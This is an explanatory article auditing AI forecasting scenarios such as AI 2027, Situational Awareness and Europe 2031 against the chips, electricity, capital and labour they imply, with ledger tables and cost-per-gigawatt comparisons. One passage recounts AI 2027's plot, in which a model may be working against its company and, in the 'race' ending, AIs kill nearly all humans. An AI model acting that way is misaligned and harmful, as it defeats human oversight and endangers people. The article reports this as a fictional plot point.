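# Auditing AI scenarios against the power, chips, money, labour and growth they imply

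## What a scenario audit checks

A scenario narrative is a story of how artificial intelligence might develop, told as a sequence of dated events instead of a probability distribution. Researchers, think-tank staff and investors have published several since 2024. Much of the argument over these stories is about software, particularly how soon AI systems will do the work of programmers and scientists. But the events also require enough power stations, chips, loans and electricians by particular dates. Each amount required is an implied quantity, whether or not the writers state it. A scenario audit extracts these quantities and checks whether they are consistent with each other and with outside limits.

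A single sentence in a scenario can imply large amounts of chips, money, power and labour. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes this sentence about a fictional company in its entry for late 2025: "OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen." According to the footnote, OpenBrain's campuses hold the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the company has spent $100 billion so far, 2 gigawatts of power are online, and construction should at least double the cluster through 2026. For that to happen, factories must have made the chips some months earlier. Utilities or private plants must have 2 gigawatts to spare in the right places, investors must have put up the money, and crews must have finished the buildings. The footnote gives no figure for construction labour, so an auditor has to estimate it from other building projects.

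### Units and conversions

AI chips come in several models and generations, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a technical supplement to AI 2027, converts chips to H100e by processing speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and its successor, the B200, about 2.5 × 10^15, so one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. This measure suits training a model. When a chip runs a finished model, memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, tends to limit its speed, so the count can change. Dean projects a 2027 chip that counts as 100 H100e by processing speed and 200 by memory bandwidth.

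A data centre's size is usually given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, but the figure means little unless the reader knows what it covers. Chip rating covers only the processors, whole-site peak adds cooling, networking and storage, and average draw is the site's mean power use over a year. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, puts an H100 at 700 watts by chip rating and about 1,400 watts with its share of the rest of the site, then uses a round 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent (H100e) for its projections. On those three figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 70, 140 or 100 megawatts.

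The chain from chips to watts to dollars is short. Let N be the number of chips in H100e, w the whole-site peak power per H100e, and c the capital cost per H100e, including the building. Then peak power P and capital cost K are

P = N × w

K = N × c

If a site draws on average a fraction a of its peak power P, its energy use over a year is a × P × 8,760 hours. If each of N H100e can perform f operations a second and the software keeps a fraction u of that capacity busy, a training run lasting t seconds performs N × f × u × t operations.

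The footnote on OpenBrain's cluster is a small example of a consistent set of figures. Dividing 2 GW by 2.5 million gives w = 800 watts. Dean's peak figures are 1,000 watts per H100e for H100s and 680 for B200s, so 800 suits a mix of the two, which is about what a company building in 2025 would own. Dividing $100 billion by 2.5 million gives c = $40,000, Dean's figure for 2024 hardware. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the finished cluster could train a model with 10^28 operations in 150 days. If every chip is used for that run, u is 31 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Dean uses when budgeting the leading company's computation.

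An audit can convert labour into money in the same way. In January 2027 OpenBrain pays human workers to record themselves solving long tasks. A footnote gives the cost as $4 billion a year, for roughly 20,000 full-time workers at 2,000 hours each and $100 an hour.

Auditors also have to distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as chips installed, and a flow is an amount added or lost per period, such as chips made or retired. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to a 2026 scenario about Europe, projects that the world's AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Chipmakers would have to supply more than the 340 GW difference, because they would also have to replace retired chips. If a chip stays useful for roughly four years, as Dean assumes, most of the chips running in early 2026 will need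 replacing before the forecast ends.

At any given time, one input, called the binding constraint, usually limits output, and more of the other inputs does not help until that constraint eases. Forecasters name different constraints. Situational Awareness names electric power for the large clusters of 2026 and 2028. Dean expects two steps in chipmaking to limit output through 2027: advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into one AI chip, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need to run at full speed. Europe 2031 attributes a slowdown towards 2031 mainly to EUV tools, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different years and, in the case of power, a different part of the supply chain.

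### The narratives that recur

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The series extrapolates trends in computing power and software efficiency, each growing about threefold a year, and adds gains from turning chatbots into agents. Hundreds of millions of AGIs would then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. *Situational Awareness* is the most explicit of the narratives discussed here about its industrial needs. The largest training cluster grows from about 1 million H100e and 1 GW around 2026 to 100 million H100e, 100 GW and more than $1 trillion around 2030. By then, world AI investment reaches about $8 trillion a year, and AI chips require four times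 the 2024 leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Aschenbrenner describes all of these figures as back-of-the-envelope.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, led the work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text as a story. In it, a company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The plot splits that October, when an oversight committee votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model and has a superintelligent successor by the end of the year, and the AIs kill nearly all humans in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the model down and returns to weaker ones, and humans remain in control. In Dean's supplement, the world's stock of AI chips grows from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the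 end of 2027, when the leading company uses about 10 GW. In the story, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's web edition gives its aim as "predictive accuracy". In a November 2025 note, the group explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median dates were somewhat later.

A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors released Europe 2031 in June 2026. They tell the story through two fictional characters and describe it as a plausible future, not a prediction. At the start, Europe holds about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The US rations frontier AI by country in 2029 and moves to seize ASML in 2031. The compute supplement gives Europe about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031, and the US a little under 70 per cent of the world total. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday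 AI scenario comes alive* puts the gap between Europe and the US at over 200 GW, up from about 16 GW at the start. The supplement measures capacity in gigawatts because grid planners use them, but this makes China's position look stronger. China has 11.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents (H100e). Those shares imply that Chinese hardware uses about two and a half times as much power per H100e as everyone else's.

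Some scenarios go beyond software to an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, so physical production grows ever faster. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* from US input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder gives no start date and allows that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050, so an audit can test the growth rates but not the timing. *AI 2027* gives dates for a similar explosion. By the end of 2028, its robot economy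 would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy.

### Consistency, feasibility and accuracy

An audit can check whether a scenario's numbers agree with each other, whether the world could supply the power, chips, money and labour they imply, and whether later events matched them. Each check needs different evidence, and the same scenario can pass one check and fail another.

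A scenario is internally consistent if its numbers agree with each other, and checking this takes little more than the conversions above. For example, the web edition of *AI 2027* gives 38 GW of world AI power and $35 billion of OpenBrain revenue for 2026, while Dean's supplement gives 29 GW and $45 billion. A mismatch of that size suggests that the figures come from two drafts or use two definitions. It is a reason to be careful with the figures, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build 38 GW.

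Testing a scenario's feasibility requires outside data on factories, grids, lenders and lead times. Europe 2031 includes such a test. It assumes the world will have about 700 EUV tools by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onwards. It then allots half of that output to AI, 390 to 430 GW, and notes that its forecast of 373 GW fits. This result depends heavily on the share allotted to AI. At 40 per cent, the same tools would yield 312 to 348 GW, about enough for the growth in installed AI capacity but with almost nothing left to replace old chips. Most feasibility tests depend on a similar assumption about AI's share, because data centres compete with other buyers for nearly everything they use.

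A scenario's accuracy can't be checked until its dates have passed, and scenario writers differ in how far they accept that test. The AI Futures Project invites scoring, while Europe 2031 says that exact dates and events "are not the point". One event in Europe 2031 can already be compared with a real one. The Parliament Magazine reports that two days after the scenario's release, the US government demanded that Anthropic bar foreigners and anyone outside the country from its Fable model. The scenario had placed a restriction of this kind in 2029. Binder describes the measure as temporary, so the match is looser than it first appears. The demand was a political event, and calculating the electricity a scenario requires would not have helped to date it.

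### How much a pass or a failure proves

Passing an audit removes one reason to reject a scenario. The probability that a scenario comes true is the probability that its physical inputs exist, multiplied by the probability that its events happen given those inputs. An audit helps estimate only the first of these. Even if the inputs are 90 per cent likely, the scenario could have a one in a hundred chance of coming true.

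Dean describes the sections of *AI 2027* on chip production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, and the later ones, on how a company would use the chips and what it would earn, as depending far more on the rapid AI progress in the plot. The world could therefore reach 100 million H100e on schedule without any AI automating research. The scenario's two endings share all their data centres up to the autumn of 2027, so an audit of that period must pass both or fail both, even though they end in opposite ways.

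Physical tests cannot check some other premises. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a critique of the European scenario, objects to the scenario's picture of AI as a race with a single ranking. In that picture, a middle power's market access, skilled people and industrial capacity count for little unless they take it to the top. Whether the picture is right affects the whole plot, but the power and chip figures would be the same either way.

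Failure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a growing stock reaches most levels eventually. Suppose a story needs k times the chips that will exist on its date, and the stock grows by a factor g each year. The story then has to wait

delay = ln k / ln g years.

If the chip supply grows by Dean's factor of 2.25 a year, a cluster that needs twice the available chips is about ten months early. At the factor of 1.25 that Europe 2031 expects by 2031, it is a little over three years early. So a shortage may matter little to a scenario in the fast-growing years but delay it into the next decade if it comes later. Binder makes a similar argument about the slow spread of new technology, which would delay an industrial explosion "but not stop it", and compares a few years of lag with decades of uncertainty over when AGI arrives.

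That defence works well for a claim about where things are heading but less well for a plot, because a shortage seldom delays everyone equally. When OpenBrain's oversight committee must choose between racing and slowing down, its Chinese rival is two months behind, and that narrow lead is the main argument for racing. If only the US had to wait ten months for power, the rival would be ahead, and the committee would face a different decision from the one both endings depend on.

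## Accounting checks: whether a scenario's own numbers add up

An audit can start before anyone collects outside data, because a scenario's figures constrain each other. If a writer gives the number of chips in use at the start and end of a year and the number made in between, the number that left service follows:

stock at year end = stock at year start + production − retirements

This is an identity, so it holds by the definition of its terms. When a scenario's figures break it, at least one of them is wrong or mislabelled. A second rule is that every chip, watt or dollar used in the scenario must come from that year's output or an existing stock, and two users can't have the same chip at the same time. Checking figures against both rules exposes missing retirements, double counting and mismatched units.

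The method is older than AI. Chemical engineers draw up a material balance for a plant, in which everything that goes in must either come out, perhaps in another form, or accumulate inside. Soviet planners used the same name for their annual tables of sources and uses for goods such as coal and steel. Economists extended the idea to money. In *Monetary Economics* (2007), a textbook on stock-flow-consistent modelling, Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie enter every payment twice, once for the sector that pays it and once for the sector that receives it, so that every row and column sums to zero. A sector that spends more than its income must borrow or run down its savings, so it starts the next year with more debt or less savings. By the same logic, a scenario in which companies buy $1 trillion of equipment also implies $1 trillion of revenue, savings or loans, even if its writers never mention where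 the money came from.

### The AI 2027 ledger

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* suits this kind of check because it sets out production, stocks, costs and power side by side for five years. The table below gives Dean's figures, with two calculated rows in italics.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
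| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| *Implied retirements (million H100e)* | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardware cost per H100e ($ thousand) | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| *Output × hardware cost ($ billion)* | 100 | 200 | 275 | 500 | 900 |
| Total spending ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
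| Power per H100e (watts) | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Output should equal chip area multiplied by performance, and it does. For 2027, 25 million × 2.4 = 60 million H100e. The largest gap is in 2026, when the product is 26.2 million and the table has 25 million, which rounding can explain. The past trend would give a 2027 performance figure of 2.2, but Dean raises it to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario automate the design of specialised chips. At 2.2, output would be 55 million H100e, so about a twelfth of the year's output depends on the scenario's plot, although Dean presents this part of the supplement as relatively independent of it.

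The stock row is less consistent. The world starts 2025 with 8.5 million H100e and adds 11 million, which makes 19.5 million, but the table lists 18 million, so 1.5 million must have retired. The same calculation gives 3 million retirements in 2026 and none in 2027, when 40 million plus 60 million is exactly the 100 million listed. But under Dean's assumption that chips last four years, the 2 million H100e made in 2023 should retire in 2027, and the earlier retirements are too high. Retirements from 2024 to 2026 total 5 million, but only 4 million H100e existed at the end of 2023, so at least 1 million must have retired before they were three years old.

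These errors almost cancel. If every chip works for four years, the stock at the end of 2027 is the output of the last four years, 5 + 11 + 25 + 60 = 101 million H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. A three-year lifespan would give a stock of 96 million, and a six-year lifespan would give at most 105 million.

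Retirements matter little here because output grows so fast. If output multiplies by p each year and chips last L years, this year's retirements are 1/p^L of this year's output. Dean's output more than doubles every year, and the 2 million H100e due to retire in 2027 are about 3 per cent of that year's output. If p were only 1.25 and chips lasted four years, replacing retired chips would take 41 per cent of output. Leaving out retirements is therefore harmless in a scenario that ends in 2027, but it would be a serious error in one that continues into a decade of slower growth.

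A larger uncertainty is whether the stock Dean calls "available" means chips sold or chips operating. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes a quarter of a year to go from sale to use. Dean's figure for the same date, 18 million, falls between the two. The gap is much bigger by 2027, when a quarter of the year's output is 15 million H100e, so 100 million sold might mean 85 million or fewer operating. Only operating chips can train a model or do research in the story.

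In the power row, a reader can easily mistake a flow for a stock. Multiplying 100 million H100e by 550 watts gives 55 GW, but Dean's total is 62 GW. The figures agree if 550 watts describes only the chips made in 2027, which add 60 million × 550 watts = 33 GW to the 29 GW already running. Dean's chip specifications support this reading, since they list Nvidia's Rubin chip as six times as fast as an H100, with a peak draw of about 3,300 watts, or 550 watts per H100e. The reading also works for 2026 if the power used by retired chips is subtracted. New chips raise the total from 15 GW to 32.5 GW, and retiring 3 million H100e at the 2023 rate of 1,300 watts each removes 3.9 GW, leaving 28.6 GW, close to Dean's 29. The average for all chips in service at the end of 2027 is therefore 620 watts per H100e.

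### Spending and users in the ledger

Dean labels the unit-cost row "total cost of ownership", which normally includes electricity and maintenance, but according to the footnote the row covers only computing hardware, such as servers and networking. The footnote to total spending adds data-centre infrastructure such as cooling. Subtracting hardware spending from total spending leaves the amount available for everything except the computers. In 2025 this is $125 billion for 6 GW of added AI capacity, or about $21 billion per gigawatt. In 2027 it is $100 billion for 33 GW, or $3 billion per gigawatt.

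That price is too low. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and its systems, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The building and power costs together come to $13 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Dean's 33 GW would need about $430 billion on top of the $900 billion for hardware, bringing total AI spending in 2027 to about $1.3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Shifting some payments to earlier years would not close the gap, because the table leaves only $7 billion per gigawatt for these costs over 2024 to 2027 as a whole. Dean's hardware spending is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, at $27 billion per gigawatt of new capacity in 2027 compared with $28 billion for the campus.

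The rule that every use needs a source applies to Dean's division of the world's chips. The shares of the nine groups of owners in 2027 sum to 100 per cent, but the users' shares sum to about 104. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the rest of the US, the rest of the world, and the AGI projects of Google, Meta and China together use 99 per cent, and other work at Google, at Meta and in China needs about 5 per cent more. Most of the excess comes from xAI. Dean derives the company's use from what it owns, but gives its share as 9 per cent in the section on owners and 12 per cent in the section on users. On a stock of 100 million H100e, the difference is 3 million that no owner supplies.

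Two of the supplement's tables also give different computing costs for the leading company. One gives $30 billion for 2026 and $120 billion for 2027 (the sum of its four quarterly figures), while the other gives $40 billion and $100 billion. The totals from 2024 through 2027 are $168 billion and $162 billion, so the tables differ mainly in when the spending occurs.

Correcting these errors would not change the scenario much. The ledger's largest error, leaving out $330 billion for buildings and power, affects how investors would have to finance spending in 2027 more than it affects the number of chips.

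### What a gigawatt costs

The comparison with Van Nieuwerburgh uses a ratio that works for any scenario with figures for both money and power. Dividing capital cost by peak power gives the cost per gigawatt:

K / P = c / w

where c is again the cost per H100e and w the power per H100e. Published estimates of this ratio range from about $30 billion to $80 billion. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about prices, and part of it comes from different definitions.

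A data centre costs more per gigawatt of server power than per gigawatt of whole-site power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the site's power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power for the same sites. Van Nieuwerburgh uses whole-site power. About 167 of the campus's 200 megawatts reach the computing equipment, enough for roughly 1,170 racks of 72 Nvidia chips at 142 kilowatts each. The total cost of $8.2 billion is $41 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, or $49 billion per gigawatt reaching the computing equipment.

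Prices also move quickly. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein put the cost of data centre capacity at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive hardware. By June 2026 Bernstein's own estimate had risen to $47.3 billion for sites with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* breaks down the newer figure. A rack draws 220 kilowatts and costs $9.1 million. Racks take about 78 per cent of a site's power, so a gigawatt supports 3,557 of them, which together cost $32.3 billion. Land, buildings, and mechanical and electrical equipment add $15 billion.

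Four months later Bernstein's range was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, with Vera Rubin at the top. According to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), the broker had cut its estimate of the rack's cost from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because of new expectations about memory prices and storage capacity. With the June count of racks, that cut explains $5.6 billion of the $7.8 billion fall in the Vera Rubin estimate, so Bernstein must have changed something else as well. Since Bernstein revised that estimate by 17 per cent in four months, an error margin of about a fifth seems reasonable for the cost per gigawatt.

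Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives the highest figures, $60 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. According to Reuters' *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* (2026), the 110 GW of data centres then in planning would cost about $4 trillion at a Bernstein price of $36 billion per gigawatt, but $6.6 trillion at the bottom of Huang's range.

Some figures that look like a capital cost per gigawatt are actually annual costs. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running an AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment. That includes electricity, staff and taxes, and spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment, so it depends heavily on how long the chips last. It would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

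The second is a period's total spending divided by the capacity completed in that period. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032 and 183 GW completed by the end of 2032. That is $56 billion per gigawatt, well above the $41 billion per gigawatt that a campus costs. The gap arises because the stock of unfinished sites is large in a boom, and the spending here also covers part of another 118 GW that builders will finish later.

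### The trillion-dollar, 100-gigawatt cluster

Situational Awareness puts the largest training cluster of 2030 at about 100 GW and $1 trillion or more. At $1 trillion, that is $10 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. If buildings and power supply cost $13 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for only 77 GW of data centres, without any computers.

The same table starts close to current prices. In its first row, the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 costs $500 million and draws 10 megawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The ratio then falls fivefold by 2030 because Aschenbrenner assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35 per cent a year while power stays at 1,000 watts per H100e. This lowers c and leaves w fixed, so c / w falls.

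A new generation of chips does more work per dollar and per watt, so the cost per gigawatt changes much less than either. In Bernstein's June estimate, a Vera Rubin rack had 3.5 times the computing speed of its predecessor, but the cost per gigawatt rose only 17 per cent, from about $40.5 billion.

In a forum discussion of the cluster, one commenter scaled up from a 150-megawatt cluster that cost $4 billion. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 37 GW, or seven 5 GW sites. The commenter still defended 100 GW as reasonable for the scenario, because the 37 GW would be for training only, companies would build other data centres to run finished models, and more than one company would be in the race.

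That defence counts data centres across the whole industry, which Situational Awareness covers in a separate table with separate investment figures of about $2 trillion worldwide in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. So the extra data centres can't explain why a single cluster gets 100 GW for $1 trillion.

The industry table also has a stock-and-flow problem. It gives AI's power demand in 2028 as 20 per cent of US electricity production, or about 100 GW. That is enough to run 100 million H100e at 1,000 watts each, but the table has that many shipped in 2028 alone, and chips from earlier years would still be running. If shipments double each year and chips last four years, the working stock is almost twice the latest year's shipments, so power demand is almost twice the table's figure.

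The next table repeats the forum commenter's sum with more recent prices.

| Estimate | Cost per GW ($ billion) | Capacity for $1 trillion (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025, whole-site power | about 30 | 33 |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Vera Rubin | 47.3 | 21 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 41 | 24 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | 34.6–39.5 | 25–29 |
| Huang, 2026 | 60–80 | 13–17 |

No estimate comes near 100 GW. Anyone who mistakenly used Epoch AI's annual cost of $8.5 billion would get 118 GW and conclude that Aschenbrenner's figures added up.

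The cost and power figures are inconsistent, and the number of chips helps to show which one to change. The cluster is supposed to hold 100 million H100e. Dean expects new hardware to need 550 watts per H100e in 2027 and assumes that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 a year, which would cut the requirement to about 275 watts in 2030. On those figures, 100 million H100e need 27.5 GW and, at $41 billion per gigawatt, cost about $1.1 trillion. So the trillion dollars and the 100 million H100e are consistent, and the power figure is about four times too high. If Huang's prices are right, the same cluster would cost $1.7 trillion to $2.2 trillion.

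Aschenbrenner would probably resist that correction, because he expects that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, companies would use the same amount of power and get more computing from it. The scenario could instead keep the 100 GW, but the cluster would then hold about 360 million H100e and cost $4.1 trillion. The choice affects the rest of an audit, since the first correction makes the cluster much easier to power and the second makes it four times as expensive.

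### Double counting and the limits of consistency

Double counting is most likely where one company owns chips and another uses them. In Dean's projection for 2027, Microsoft owns 18 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and OpenAI uses 20 per cent, much of it rented from Microsoft. Adding the two shares to get 38 per cent would count many chips twice. Spending can be double counted too. The supplement lists both OpenAI's rent and Microsoft's purchase of the chips, and a reader who added them to find the cost of the build-out would count the same hardware twice. Dean avoids the problem by keeping owners and users in separate lists. When a scenario reports only a company's "compute", the auditor has to guess whether the company owns or rents it.

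Rounding alone can produce small mismatches. Most scenario figures have one or two significant digits, so a stock of "40 million" might be 38 or 42 million. The 3 million H100e that seem to retire in 2026 may only reflect a rounded total. Before treating a gap as an error, an auditor should work out how much of it rounding could explain. The fourfold gap in the trillion-dollar cluster is far too large to come from rounding.

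A scenario can also pass all of these checks and still be impossible. Suppose Dean had multiplied chip area, output, stocks, spending and power by ten in every year. Output would still equal area times performance, the stocks would still follow from production and retirements, and the cost per gigawatt would be the same. The identities only relate the scenario's quantities to one another, so they hold at any scale. But the factories would have to make 250 million H100-sized chips in 2027, more than three times what Dean estimates TSMC's two most advanced production lines could have made in 2023. The data centres would need 620 GW.

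## Engineering estimates: the electricity a scenario needs

To test whether a scenario's power demand is feasible, an auditor has to estimate how much electricity its chips would use and how much utilities and private plants could supply by the scenario's date. Published figures for the same year often differ by a factor of two or more, largely because they count different things.

### From one chip to a data centre

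Engineers start with the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, cooling and networking equipment. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit, puts the total for a large cluster at about 1,500 watts per chip. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of 150 megawatts, matches this figure.

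The whole-site peak per chip is the chip's rating multiplied by an overhead factor. For Colossus, the factor is 2.1. Epoch AI's newer estimates use 2.5, based on a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers, so the chips use 40 per cent of the power. Most of the overhead is in the computing equipment. Cooling and other building systems typically add less than 30 per cent to that equipment's power at the largest companies' AI sites. Google reports an average of 10 per cent, so better cooling can't reduce a scenario's demand by much.

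Average power draw is lower than the peak. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70 per cent of their rated capacity on average, and Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) assumes the same share for all US data centres. Older estimates for data centres in general were 40 to 60 per cent. These shares are different from u, the fraction used earlier for training runs. Multiplying peak power by u would make a scenario's electricity demand far too low, because a chip still draws power while it waits for data.

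A forecast also needs a rate of improvement in computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have improved by 40 per cent a year and a broader set of chips by 26 per cent. Over five years those rates compound to factors of 5.4 and 3.2, so the slower rate implies 1.7 times as much power for the same computing in 2030.

### AI capacity at the start of 2026

Dean's table for *AI 2027* has 15 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025. RAND, a US research organisation, gives a figure of about 20 GW, and Epoch AI estimates 30 GW.

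The RAND figure is a forecast from early 2025. RAND put the world capacity of AI data centres at 10.7 GW at the start of that year, and its *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) expected them to need another 10 GW by the end. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats the total as 21 GW straight after a sentence about the United States, so a reader could easily mistake the world total for an American one.

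Epoch AI estimated 30 GW by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its power rating and then by 2.5. The result is the peak power that whole sites would draw if every chip sold were running at full load, including chips still in transit or waiting for a building.

Dean and Epoch AI give similar chip counts for the end of 2025, 18 million H100e and about 20 million, but their power figures are 15 GW and 30 GW. That works out to 833 watts per H100e for Dean and 1,500 for Epoch AI. The 1.8-fold difference in power per H100e and the 1.1-fold difference in chip count together account for the whole twofold gap in power. Dean allows only 1,000 watts for an H100 and its share of the site, compared with 1,500 watts at Colossus, so the power figure in *AI 2027* was too low even though its chip count was about right.

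Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW is too high to compare with what grids were supplying, because it covers 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were operating. Those 16 million would draw roughly 24 GW at peak, or about 17 GW on average if they drew 70 per cent of peak.

An estimate from the research firm Gartner, made by a different method, gives a similar answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, Gartner puts the electricity use of AI servers at 95 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and 175 TWh in 2026. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives averages of 10.8 GW and 20 GW, so AI servers were drawing about 15 GW at the turn of the year. Adding 20 per cent for cooling and dividing by 0.7 to convert average power to peak gives about 26 GW. A scenario that starts in January 2026 should therefore have about 25 GW of operating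 AI capacity, measured as whole-site peak.

### Shares of the US power supply

Of the 62 GW in Dean's table for 2027, 50 GW would be in the US, which Dean describes as about 3.5 per cent of US power capacity. Situational Awareness estimates that its 100 GW cluster would need more than 20 per cent of US electricity production. That share seems about six times as large as Dean's, but the cluster needs only twice as many gigawatts. The rest of the gap arises because Dean's percentage is a share of capacity, while the cluster's is a share of production.

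| Measure of US supply | Size (GW) | 50 GW as a share | 100 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed generating capacity, Dean's 2027 figure | 1,350 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Peak summer demand in 2027, implied by Goldman Sachs | about 775 | 6.5% | 13% |
| Average output, 2023 | 477 | 10.5% | 21% |

For questions about fuel or annual generation, the demand of a data centre that runs day and night is better compared with average electricity output than with installed capacity. Installed capacity counts a solar farm at its midday maximum, although solar panels typically average only 15 to 25 per cent of that, and it includes plants that run for only a few days a year. Data centres drawing a constant 50 GW would use about a tenth of US electricity, or 7 per cent if they averaged 70 per cent of that peak.

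Grid reliability is best judged by comparing data centres' demand with total demand on the hottest afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Goldman Sachs expects data centres of all kinds to account for 8.5 per cent of US summer peak demand in 2027, up from 4.1 per cent in 2025. RAND's *To meet AI energy demands* (2025) warns that AI's needs may exceed the "net energy capacity" of the US grid by 2030. The warning makes sense only if "net" means the capacity left after meeting other customers' needs, because even RAND's forecast of AI's needs worldwide is about a quarter of installed US capacity.

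National shares also don't show local shortages. Power plants in Texas can't relieve a shortage in Virginia if the lines between them are full or don't exist. Goldman Sachs expects only slight tightening in Texas and Georgia, where developers plan many new power plants, but higher risks to reliability in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets.

### What the main studies project

Some studies project the power needed for one training run, and others project it for all AI or all data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, covers every kind of data centre in its 2026 figures, as does Goldman Sachs.

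| Study | Quantity | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Supply available to one US training run by 2030 | 1–5 GW on one site, 2–45 GW across several |
| EPRI, 2025 | Demand of the largest training run in 2030 | 4–16 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | World AI capacity in 2030 | 60–140 GW |
| RAND, 2025 | World AI capacity | 68 GW in 2027, 327 GW in 2030 |
| IEA, 2026 | Electricity used by all data centres worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030 |
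| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Average demand of all US data centres | 31 GW in 2025, 66 GW in 2027 |

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) began by estimating how much power a training run in 2030 would need if the existing trend continued. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Better chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by two and longer training by three, leaving about 6 GW. Epoch AI then estimated that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, that other uses would take 60 GW, and that the largest AI company could put about a quarter of the remaining 30 GW into one run. That gives about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW because growth and current capacity are uncertain. Goldman Sachs now expects US data centres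 to reach 95 GW by the end of 2027, so the 2024 supply estimate is mainly of historical interest.

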